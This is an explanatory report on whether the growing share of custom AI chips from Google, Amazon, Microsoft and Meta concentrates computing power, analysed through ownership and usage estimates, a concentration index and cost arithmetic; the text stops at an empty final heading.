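# Does a larger share of custom AI chips concentrate computing power among the companies that design them?

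## The chips, their owners and the two opposing views

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic inside AI models. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* explains that most of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication, the multiplying and adding of large grids of numbers. An accelerator is fast because it does very many of these small steps at the same time. AI companies need accelerators to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers over a huge body of data, and then to run the trained model for users, which is called inference. *Topic Overview* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, puts the price of the chips at tens of thousands of dollars each and reports that demand continues to exceed supply. Because the chips are scarce, anyone who decides where they go has some say over who can build advanced AI.

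Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) supply over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all buy many Nvidia chips but now also design their own, which make up a growing share of new capacity. One view is that this shift entrenches the four companies because everyone else will have to rent computing power from them, while the opposing view is that it frees buyers from depending on Nvidia alone.

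### Custom chips and merchant chips

Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design merchant chips, which are accelerators sold to any buyer. A custom chip is an accelerator that a company designs, or has another firm design, for its own needs. The trade press calls it a custom ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit).

The engineering often differs too. A GPU can run a wide range of programs, which suits a seller with many kinds of customer. Google's and Amazon's chips are systolic arrays, grids of simple units that pass numbers from neighbor to neighbor, so the chip can fetch a number from memory once and use it many times. Nvidia's GPUs also contain matrix circuits, so the engineering is not what makes a chip custom. The commercial difference matters more for concentration. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts the cost of an Nvidia chip as the price a customer pays Nvidia, and the cost of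 a Google chip as the price Google pays its supply partner. A company with a custom chip does not have to wait for an outside seller to rank it among other buyers.

Some custom chips are also captive, meaning outsiders cannot buy them and can at most rent them in the designer's own data centers. A captive chip adds to the world's computing capacity, but its designer alone decides who uses it. Keeping a chip captive is a business decision that the designer can reverse, as Google has done.

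### From design to use

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs software on Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Google designs the architecture of these chips. Broadcom, its design partner, works out the physical layout of the circuits and places the manufacturing order. Epoch AI summarizes this arrangement as Google buying TPUs from Broadcom.

The order goes to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which makes the silicon and then mounts it beside stacks of fast memory using a process called CoWoS. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes this packaging step as a tighter limit on output than making the silicon. Nvidia had secured roughly 60% of the packaging capacity, Broadcom about 15% and AMD about 11%. The finished chips go into a Google data center, Google's cloud business rents them out, and Anthropic trains or runs Claude on them.

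In that example Google is the designer, the owner of the data center and the cloud operator. When its own lab, Google DeepMind, uses the chip, Google is the user as well. Other chips change hands more often. Nvidia designs a GPU, TSMC makes it, a firm such as Dell or Supermicro builds the server around it, a cloud company called CoreWeave rents it out, and OpenAI uses it. Even TPUs no longer have to stay with Google: Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google's TPU Moment*, reports that Oracle has become the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them. Financiers can enter the chain too. Broadcom has teamed up with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, and closed a first tranche of $35 billion for Anthropic in June 2026. (Large computing deals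 come in gigawatts, the electric power that the equipment draws.)

The companies at the end of the chain include hyperscalers, neoclouds and frontier labs. Hyperscalers run the largest data center operations. In the United States they are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that these five together own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. The four that have their own AI chip designs, all but Oracle, are the chip-owning hyperscalers. All five except Meta rent out part of their capacity. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Frontier labs train the most capable models. Some are independent, like OpenAI and Anthropic, and some belong to a larger company, like Google DeepMind. The two independent labs get almost all of their computing capacity from hyperscalers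 and other cloud companies, so a change in who controls the chips changes who controls their main input.

### The four main custom chips

Chips differ a good deal in computing power, so Epoch AI expresses each one as a multiple of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It divides the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's seventh-generation TPU equals about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them provide about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on specifications on paper, and real performance also depends on memory and software.

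The capacities below follow from the 8-bit speeds that Tom's Hardware lists, divided in the same way.

| Chip | Designer, with design partners | A recent generation, in H100-equivalents per chip | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Google, with Broadcom and MediaTek | TPU v7 (Ironwood): 2.3 | Rent, and since 2026 also purchase |
| Trainium | Amazon, with Marvell and Alchip | Trainium3: 1.3 | Rent from Amazon's cloud, AWS |
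| Maia | Microsoft, with Marvell | Maia 200: 2.5 | Through services that Microsoft runs |
| MTIA | Meta, with Broadcom | MTIA 400: 3.0 | None |

The TPU is the oldest of the four. Google has worked on it with Broadcom since 2014 and trains its Gemini models on it. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, now lists TPUs for Anthropic as a separate shipment. The TPU is therefore no longer made only for Google's own use.

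Trainium is designed by Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip design company that Amazon bought in 2015. Its best-known user is Anthropic, which by October 2025 was using about 500,000 Trainium2 chips on one Amazon campus in Indiana. Amazon does not yet sell Trainium chips to other companies, but it is preparing to sell them chips, according to a Bloomberg story of November 29, 2026 that appears in Accept All's *Chips & compute*.

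Microsoft's Maia 200 is harder to classify because it runs an outside lab's models, but Tom's Hardware mentions no customer that rents it directly. Microsoft deployed the chip in January 2026 and uses it to run OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models and its own Microsoft 365 Copilot. The first Maia never ran production AI services at scale.

Meta's MTIA is the clearest example of a chip that only its owner uses. Meta has no cloud business through which to rent out the chips, and has installed hundreds of thousands of them to run inference for Facebook and Instagram. Meta still trains its frontier models on Nvidia hardware.

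Meta and Microsoft produce far fewer custom chips than Google and Amazon, which is Epoch AI's reason for leaving them out of its ownership figures. For now, a rising custom share mostly means more Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. OpenAI has also joined the designers with a chip called Jalapeño. *'This is how AI should be used'* (Roach, 2026) describes how AI assisted in its design.

### How large the custom share is

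Custom chips make up about 46% of the high-end accelerators shipped to cloud data centers in 2026, or about 7.2 million out of 15.8 million. These figures are inferred from the 2027 growth rates in *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026), an October forecast by the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES.

That is a count of chips, which overstates the custom chips' share of computing power because many of them have been weaker than Nvidia's. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the computing power of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 has about two and a half times as much as an H100. By Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates, TPUs and Trainium made up roughly 30% of the capacity sold in the third quarter of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. In March, Epoch AI cut its estimate of all Trainium2 shipments from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, which lowers the share to about 27% if the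 cut falls evenly across the quarters.

The gap between the two measures is probably closing. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents. That is 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the same as a B200, although Nvidia is also moving to a stronger generation. Measured by capacity, the custom share for 2026 is most likely between the 2025 figure and 46%.

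TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, gives a lower figure, 27.8%, but it counts servers instead of chips. Some servers hold many more chips than others, so this figure and the chip count can both be correct.

### The two arguments

Argument A holds that a larger custom share concentrates computing power among the companies that design the chips.

- A1. A company that designs its own chip gets accelerators more cheaply and with more certainty than one that must buy them from Nvidia.
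- A2. It therefore comes to own a larger part of the world's computing capacity than it otherwise would.
- A3. When capacity is short, it puts its own AI lab and products ahead of outside customers.
- A4. Labs without chips of their own therefore come to depend on companies that compete with them.

Argument B is that a larger share of custom chips spreads computing power. It depends on allocation control, meaning the power to decide who gets scarce chips or computing time, when, and on what terms.

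- B1. Every additional chip design that can do the same work gives buyers somewhere else to go, which weakens Nvidia's allocation control.
- B2. The supply open to outsiders broadens, because more companies offer chips or computing time.
- B3. Labs can choose among suppliers and so get better terms.

Both arguments assume that custom chips can replace Nvidia's in serious work. If they could not, their designers would gain little from having them and Nvidia would lose little, so A1 and B1 would both fail. The arguments differ on what a designer does with its chips. Argument B holds only if the designer lets outsiders use them, and argument A holds only if it keeps outsiders out or at least makes them wait. One company can do both at different times, renting freely when it has spare capacity and giving its own lab priority when it does not.

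The premises also do not automatically follow from one another. A2 holds only if companies that save money on chips buy more of them, but they may just keep the money. B2 is open to doubt because TSMC makes all these designers' chips, which depend on the same packaging lines. When those lines are full, a TPU may take the place of a GPU that someone else would have bought, so buyers would have more sellers to approach but no more chips to buy.

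Both arguments could also be partly right. Nvidia could lose control over who gets computing power, and Google could gain it. At best, this would have both benefits and drawbacks for an independent lab, because Nvidia earns its money by selling chips, whereas Google also has Gemini, which competes with the models of the labs that rent its TPUs.

Much of the evidence supports both views for this reason. In an excerpt Amazon published from its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, chief executive Andy Jassy said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both made very large, multi-year commitments to Trainium. This fits argument B's prediction that independent labs will adopt an alternative to Nvidia. Jassy added that Trainium2 had largely sold out, that Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed, and that customers had already reserved much of Trainium4, which was still about 18 months from broad release.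 A lab that seeks Trainium capacity late has one more potential supplier, but it still depends on Amazon to allocate it some.

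## Measuring concentration: who owns, who uses and who decides

Amazon owns the Trainium2 chips on its campus in Indiana, Anthropic uses them, and Amazon decides who may reserve the next generation. "Concentration" can refer to any of these relationships, and its meaning is not always the same in the two arguments. Premise A2, that chip designers come to own more of the world's capacity, is about ownership. A3 (designers put their own labs first) and B1 (buyers gain alternatives to Nvidia) are about who controls the allocation of chips. A4 and B3 concern the independent labs, which mostly use chips that other companies own.

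### Three relationships to a chip

Ownership can be hard to assign because some data centers have several owners and others serve as collateral for loans. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns it without strict legal or financial criteria. When a lab rents a chip from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts the cloud company as the owner. A lab uses a chip when it does research, trains a model or runs a model for customers on it, whoever owns the chip.

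At the end of 2025 OpenAI rented nearly all of its computing capacity, mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. It would hardly appear in a count of chips owned, yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) ranks it first among the labs by use, with a median estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Google, by contrast, owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, but its lab, Google DeepMind, used only about 1.58 million, because Google also rents capacity to outsiders and runs its other products on it.

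The owner of a chip does not always control who uses it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI reportedly rents most of its capacity under long-term contracts, which give it use of the same chips for several years. During such a contract, the cloud company presumably cannot reassign the chips to a customer who would pay more. It regains control when the contract ends, and throughout the contract it still decides who will use the chips it has yet to install.

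A lab's models can also run on chips that the lab cannot direct. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own cloud, Azure, and sells access to them. The chips behind this service may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, but OpenAI has no operational control over them and cannot switch them to research. OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from this service until a renegotiation in April 2026 ended its share.

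Sometimes the company in control neither owns nor uses the chip. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, so it decides who uses chips that ownership figures attribute to another company. Use can also pass from one lab to a competitor without changing the ownership figures. In 2026, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

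Ownership and use have been estimated, but nobody has a comparable number for allocation control. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to mapping it. The paper uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace who supplies whom with chips, computing time, models and money among about 9,700 organizations. It treats dependence on a scarce input as a source of power, because a few suppliers can set the terms of access. But public documents leave out private deals, and the clauses that matter most here, such as who gets priority in a shortage, are usually private. Evidence on allocation control therefore has to come from individual contracts and from how suppliers behave when chips run short.

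### What the hyperscalers own

Epoch AI's latest ownership estimates are for the fourth quarter of 2025, because the data for the first quarter of 2026 were not yet final. It estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's capacity, and Epoch AI attributes around three quarters of Google's share to TPUs. Those TPUs amounted to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 3.1 million to 4.5 million. The other four companies each rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

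Companies do not publish inventories of their chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many each vendor has sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers. To divide Nvidia's chips, it relies mainly on the company's repeated statement in earnings commentary that large cloud companies bring in about half of its data center revenue. In January 2025, Bloomberg analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google's parent company, Alphabet, for 5.6%.

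Epoch AI then compares such estimates with what the buyers spend on buildings and equipment. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, the portion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

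Large buyers get discounts, so their share of revenue understates their share of chips. Suppose hyperscalers buy a fraction h of the chips at a discount d from the full price p. The average price is p(1 − hd), while a hyperscaler pays p(1 − d), so a hyperscaler gets (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips per dollar as buyers overall. With h at one half and a discount of 5% to 10%, the ratio is between 1.03 and 1.06, and Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly. It runs the whole model many times, with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and reports the median.

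Epoch AI treats custom chips much more simply, crediting every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. That assumption was reasonable for 2025, when outsiders had probably received few or none of these chips, but it no longer holds for 2026.

Epoch AI's estimate of the hyperscalers' share can evidently be off by several percentage points. It first announced that the five companies controlled about two thirds of the world's computing capacity, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. In April 2026, according to its changelog, it found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". Removing the duplicates cut the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, and the five companies' share rose to 71%. The estimated increase since early 2024 stayed about the same.

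Other limits bear more directly on custom chips:

- The five companies include Oracle, which owned about 5% of the world total. The four that design their own chips therefore owned about 66%.
- Counting Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA, which Epoch AI leaves out, would raise the hyperscalers' share, though probably not by much. If the two came to 500,000 H100-equivalents, a number chosen only to show the scale, the share would rise from 71% to just under 72%.
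- The totals are for chips sold, and some of those were not yet running. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been through the vendors' books by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were in operation, and if it takes two quarters, about 12 million.

The H100-equivalent is also a flawed unit, because it leaves out memory and software. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. It can be badly misleading for inference. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured by 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A company's share of H100-equivalents may therefore differ considerably from its share of the capacity to serve users.

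### An index of concentration

The five largest owners' combined share is 71% whether they are equal in size or one of them owns nearly all of that. Economists and competition authorities often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which captures the difference by giving large owners more weight than their share. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* explains that it is calculated by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. Four firms with shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% give 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A single owner gives the maximum of 10,000, and a very large number of small owners gives a value near zero.

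The following calculation uses Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, rounded, with a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Owner | Capacity, millions of H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 | 17% | 289 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
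| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |
| All others | 4.4 | 22% | depends on the split |

The seven named owners contribute about 1,250 points to the index. If none of the other owners holds more than 1% of the world total, together they add at most 22 points. Even if one company held all of those other owners' chips, the index would reach about 1,730. Ownership of AI chips is therefore not highly concentrated under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which covers mergers and sets the threshold at 1,800.

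This is less reassuring than it seems, because competition authorities apply the threshold to sellers in a market, and much of this capacity is not for sale or rent. Meta's 11.5% share lowers the index by spreading ownership more widely, but a lab that needs computing time cannot rent any of it. The index also doesn't reflect whether an owner competes with the customers who rent its capacity.

The result depends heavily on whether the index compares chip designers or chip owners. Among designers, Nvidia's share of just over 60% alone contributes more than 3,600 points. Replacing Nvidia chips with TPUs would lower the index for designers, as expected under argument B. The same replacement would raise the index for owners, as expected under argument A, if Google owned the TPUs and smaller companies would otherwise have owned the Nvidia chips.

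### What the labs use

Epoch AI published its first systematic estimates of the use of computing power in September 2026. They cover the capacity that five American labs had for research, training and inference at the end of December 2025. The estimates include ranges that Epoch AI considers 90% likely to contain the true value.

| Lab | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
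| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is small compared with the uncertainty, so Google DeepMind could easily be ahead. It is much clearer that a lab can be among the largest users of computing power without owning much of it. OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, almost entirely on rented chips.

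The OpenAI estimate is among the better founded, because the company disclosed the electric power of the data centers it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year had roughly the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, allows for the power that servers and networks draw, and arrives at 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Its second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud computing spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and rental prices at the time, is close to the first, at 1.64 million.

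The evidence for Anthropic's number is weaker. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI, as a competitor, has reasons to distort the figure. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or the TPUs and Trainium chips that make up much of its fleet may be cheaper to rent. Power alone would also overstate Anthropic's computing capacity, because Trainium2 provides about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 980 for the rest of the fleet.

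It is hard to estimate how much computing power Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use, because doing so requires dividing up the parent company's chips. Google has said that about half of its machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which includes Gemini services for companies as well as rentals to outsiders. DeepMind shares the other half with products such as recommendation systems. About 4 million of Google's H100-equivalents were installed by the end of 2025, and DeepMind's share of them is roughly 40% in the median estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists DeepMind and Meta's lab as its most uncertain cases. This uncertainty matters for argument A, because it is hard to tell whether Google favors its own lab without knowing how much computing power the lab gets.

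### How the custom share affects hyperscaler ownership

A short formula connects the custom share to the hyperscalers' share of all computing capacity. Let s be the custom share. Let c be the fraction of custom chips that the five hyperscalers own, and m the fraction of merchant chips that they own, all measured in H100-equivalents. Out of every 100 units of capacity, 100s are custom chips, and hyperscalers own 100s·c of those. The remaining 100(1 − s) are merchant chips, and hyperscalers own 100(1 − s)·m of those. Their share of the total, H, is therefore

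H = s·c + (1 − s)·m.

Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, TPUs provided almost 4 million H100-equivalents and Amazon's chips about 1 million, out of a total of 20 million, so s is about 0.25. It credits all these chips to their designers, so c is 1. For H to equal 71%, m must be about 0.61.

The table starts from these values and changes one or two at a time. The three lower rows are illustrations, not forecasts.

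| Case | s | c | m | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.61 | 71% |
| Larger custom share, all else equal | 0.45 | 1 | 0.61 | 79% |
| Outsiders own about a sixth of custom chips | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 71% |
| Hyperscalers own less than half of merchant chips | 0.45 | 1 | 0.47 | 71% |

If c and m stay fixed, each additional point of custom share changes H by c − m points. With the 2025 values, it raises H by 0.39 points, because hyperscalers would have owned 61% of the merchant chips anyway. If they owned the same fraction of both kinds of chip, the custom share would not affect H.

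The effect of a larger custom share on ownership thus depends on who gets the extra custom chips and who gets the GPUs that hyperscalers no longer buy. Suppose Google installs a TPU where it would have installed an Nvidia chip. If a neocloud gets the Nvidia chip instead, the fall in m offsets some or all of the increase. If Microsoft gets it, m falls less or not at all. The Nvidia chip may also never be made, if the TPU took its place on TSMC's packaging lines.

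### Where the increase since 2024 came from

The same formula gives a rough answer to whether custom chips caused the rise from 63% to 71%. Custom chips made up about 17% or 18% of capacity in the first quarter of 2024, based on the sum of the quarterly sales estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026, adjusted for its later cut to the Trainium2 estimate. With H at 63% and c at 1, hyperscalers must have owned about 55% of merchant chips then. Both shares later rose, with custom chips' share of capacity (s) going from about 0.175 to 0.25 and hyperscalers' share of merchant chips (m) from about 0.55 to 0.61.

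Changing one input at a time, while holding the other at its average, separates the two effects. The larger custom share accounts for about 3 of the 8 points, and the hyperscalers' larger share of merchant chips for about 5. The inputs are too uncertain to support more precise figures. Epoch AI's TPU data begin only around 2023. Counting older TPUs would raise the custom share at the start, so custom chips would account for even less of the increase.

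Epoch AI also estimates that Oracle's share of Nvidia's data center sales rose from around 5% in 2024 to 7% or 8% in 2025, and Meta's from about 11% to 13%. Amazon and Google each rose from about 8% to 9%, while Microsoft stayed at 21%. Some of the growing concentration therefore came from Oracle, which has no chip of its own.

Google and Amazon, the companies with the largest custom chip programs, do not seem to have reduced their share of Nvidia's output. During this period, they used custom chips in addition to the chips they bought from Nvidia. One industry analyst reports that Google has to buy GPUs in large numbers because it cannot get enough TPUs to fill its data centers. The evidence on the two companies' shares is indirect, because Epoch AI chose its figures partly to fit Nvidia's reported totals and had little information to distinguish Amazon's purchases from Google's.

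The split into 3 points and 5 points is also only an accounting breakdown. Without TPUs, Google would surely have bought more GPUs, and m would have been higher. Estimating how much custom chips added to hyperscaler ownership would require knowing how many more GPUs Google could have obtained.

### What the newest sales imply

Ownership figures for the end of 2025 go out of date quickly. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If growth is steady at that rate, about 60% of all the capacity ever sold is less than a year old. In one quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025.

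The formula works for one year's sales as well as for the whole stock. Hyperscalers' share of total capacity rises if they get more than 71% of new capacity and falls if they get less. For 2026, the custom share of new capacity is probably between 27% and 46%, so 0.40 is a reasonable rough value for s. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's five largest cloud and hyperscale customers accounted for slightly over half of its data center revenue, a smaller share than before because sales to other customers grew faster. Corrected for discounts, that share suggests an m of about 0.55.

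If the hyperscalers also kept every new custom chip, they would get 73% of new capacity, and their share of total capacity would rise slightly. But in April 2026 Epoch AI expected 10% to 20% of the year's TPUs to go to Anthropic instead of Google. Since Amazon keeps its Trainium chips, this would lower c, the share of new custom chips that hyperscalers keep, to about 0.88, and their share of new capacity to 68%. If their share of merchant chips also returned to 0.61, they would get 72% of new capacity.

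These values are too close to 71%, and the inputs too rough, to tell whether hyperscaler ownership rose or fell in 2026, but they suggest that it was no longer rising as fast as in the previous two years. The hyperscalers' share now depends largely on who buys TPUs from Google and its partners. Parekh reports that OpenAI plans to buy them and that Oracle will rent them out. A TPU owned by OpenAI lowers the hyperscalers' share, while one owned by Oracle lowers only the share of the four companies that design chips.

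## Whether designing a chip gives a company more computing power

Google and Amazon added custom chips to their data centers without taking a smaller share of Nvidia's output. They may have more computing power than if they had used only GPUs, but that depends on premise A1, that a company with its own chip design gets accelerators more cheaply and with more certainty. Cost and certainty need separate evidence, because a cheap chip doesn't help a company if TSMC lacks the capacity to make it.

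### What Nvidia's margin costs a buyer

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after a company pays to make what it sold. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 73.4% for the quarter that ended in October 2025 and, according to GamesBeat, forecast about 75% for the next quarter. The stock analysis site Alpha Spread reports that Nvidia aimed to keep it in the mid-70s for the following year. At a 75% margin, the customer pays four times what the product cost to make.

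Some of that margin pays for work that any chip designer has to do. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research and development, were $5.8 billion in the same quarter, about 10% of revenue. A company that designs its own chip doesn't pay Nvidia's margin, but it has to pay its own engineers and write its own software.

Suppose a system costs 25 to make and Nvidia sells it for 100. The table replaces it with a custom system that costs the same to make. The design partner's margin and the performance gap are assumptions chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic.

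| System | Price | Performance | Price per unit of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Custom, at manufacturing cost | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Custom, with a design partner that earns a 50% margin | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| The same, but with a slower chip | 50 | 0.7 | 71 |

The saving shrinks from 75% to 29%, before counting the building, cooling, power equipment and network that the system also needs. If these cost 50 with either chip, the Nvidia system comes to 150 and the custom one to 100, or 143 for the same performance as Nvidia's, so the saving is only 5%. Slower chips cost more to house because their owner needs more of them, and more buildings, to do the same work.

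The result therefore depends heavily on the performance gap. Google's Ironwood has about 92% of the peak 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to the speeds listed by Tom's Hardware. With that ratio in place of 70%, the saving in the example rises from 5% to 28%. The gap in actual use may be smaller still. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm cited by Tom's Hardware, estimates that TPUs sustain roughly 90% of peak speed on transformers, the usual design of language models, while GPUs sustain 70% to 80%.

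### How many chips a design needs

A chip program has a fixed cost, F, which its owner pays whether it makes a thousand chips or a million. It covers the engineers, the design tools, the test production and the software that lets models run on the chip. If each chip saves an amount d, the program breaks even at a volume of

N = F/d.

To find d, let p be the price of a GPU, c the price of the custom chip, and r the custom chip's performance as a fraction of the GPU's. One custom chip does the work of r GPUs, so d = rp − c. If a GPU costs $50,000, a custom chip costs $25,000 and r is 0.7, then d is $10,000, and a program with an F of $1 billion breaks even at 100,000 chips. If r is 0.6, d falls to $5,000 and N doubles. If r is 0.5, the saving is zero and the program never breaks even. These prices, like F, are illustrative, and the formula leaves out the cost of buildings and power.

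At the rate Broadcom was shipping TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, Google's program would pass 100,000 chips in less than two weeks. For a small cloud company that installs 20,000 accelerators, a $1 billion design cost would add $50,000 to each one, as much as the GPU it wanted to avoid buying. The same cost is small for the largest buyers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, and $1 billion is about a seventh of one percent of that.

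A company also pays F again for each generation of chip. Meta plans a new MTIA chip roughly every six months, so each design has little time to reach its break-even volume before the next one replaces it.

This arithmetic favors very large users of chips, whether or not they own data centers. OpenAI rents nearly all of its computing capacity, but in October 2025 it signed an agreement with Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators, far above any plausible minimum. If AI tools such as those that helped design OpenAI's Jalapeño chip reduce F, N falls in the same proportion.

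Expensive components reduce the savings from designing a chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of component costs for the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, packaging 15% and logic silicon about 13%. A custom chip needs all three. If the price of memory rose by half and the design partner passed on the increase, the custom chip in the example would cost about $29,000, and the break-even volume would rise from 100,000 to about 165,000. Nvidia could absorb the same increase without raising its price and still have a margin of 67%.

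### The savings that chip designers report

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Trainium2 has about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, and that Trainium3 improves on Trainium2 by another 30% to 40%. These are Amazon's own figures, and Jassy didn't name the GPUs or the tasks. If the first figure is right, the same work costs about 23% less on Trainium2. Combining the two figures would overstate Trainium3's advantage over newer GPUs, because Nvidia's chips have also improved.

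Google claims a larger saving, estimating that an Ironwood chip costs Google about 44% less in total to own than a GB200, a Blackwell system from Nvidia. Because Ironwood has a lower peak speed, the saving per unit of computing power is smaller, at about 39%. Microsoft claims that Maia 200 delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the best hardware already in Microsoft's fleet, which is an easier standard to beat than the newest GPU on sale.

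All three companies have reasons to make their chips look good to investors and to Nvidia's salespeople, but the savings they claim are at least plausible. They are far below the 75% that Nvidia's margin alone would suggest, and about the same as the savings in the example after paying a design partner and accounting for a modest performance gap and the cost of the building.

### The record of Maia and MTIA

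Google's and Amazon's figures come from successful chip programs. Microsoft's first chip, Maia 100, was never used at large scale. According to Tom's Hardware, Microsoft reportedly designed it more for image processing than for generative AI. Its successor came about six months late, after OpenAI requested design changes that made the chip's simulations unstable and while members of the chip team were leaving.

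A delay like this can eliminate the saving. Suppose Microsoft plans a chip with 70% of the performance of the current GPU, but by the time the chip arrives, Nvidia has a GPU that is 40% faster at the same price. Microsoft's chip then has half the performance of the new GPU, and at the prices used above, d is zero.

Meta's chips have reached production, but not for training frontier models. In March 2026 Meta announced four new generations of its MTIA chip for use through 2027. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), forecasts much lower production volumes for MTIA than for Google's and Amazon's chips. Tesla worked for years on Dojo, a training chip of its own design, but disbanded the team in August 2025, having paid much of F for very few chips.

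The cost half of A1 is therefore reasonably well supported for Google and Amazon. For Microsoft, the evidence comes from one chip that has been in service for less than a year, and for Meta, it comes from a chip that does only part of the work.

### Continued GPU purchases

All four companies still buy GPUs in enormous numbers, which may seem odd if custom chips are so much cheaper. Meta expanded its agreement with Nvidia in February 2026 to cover "millions of AI chips", in a deal reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that the company will keep buying chips from Nvidia and AMD while also using its own Maia chips.

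This mainly limits the size of the advantage rather than refuting it. A company saves only on the custom part of its fleet. If computing power from custom chips cost 28% less, Google, which gets about three quarters of its capacity from TPUs, would pay 21% less for its computing power overall. A company that gets 10% of its capacity from custom chips would pay about 3% less.

The designers also make these purchases because they cannot get enough of their own custom chips, a reason unrelated to the chips' quality. TrendForce reported in April 2026 that delays in securing critical components had left Google short of materials and held back its growth.

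### Who keeps the savings

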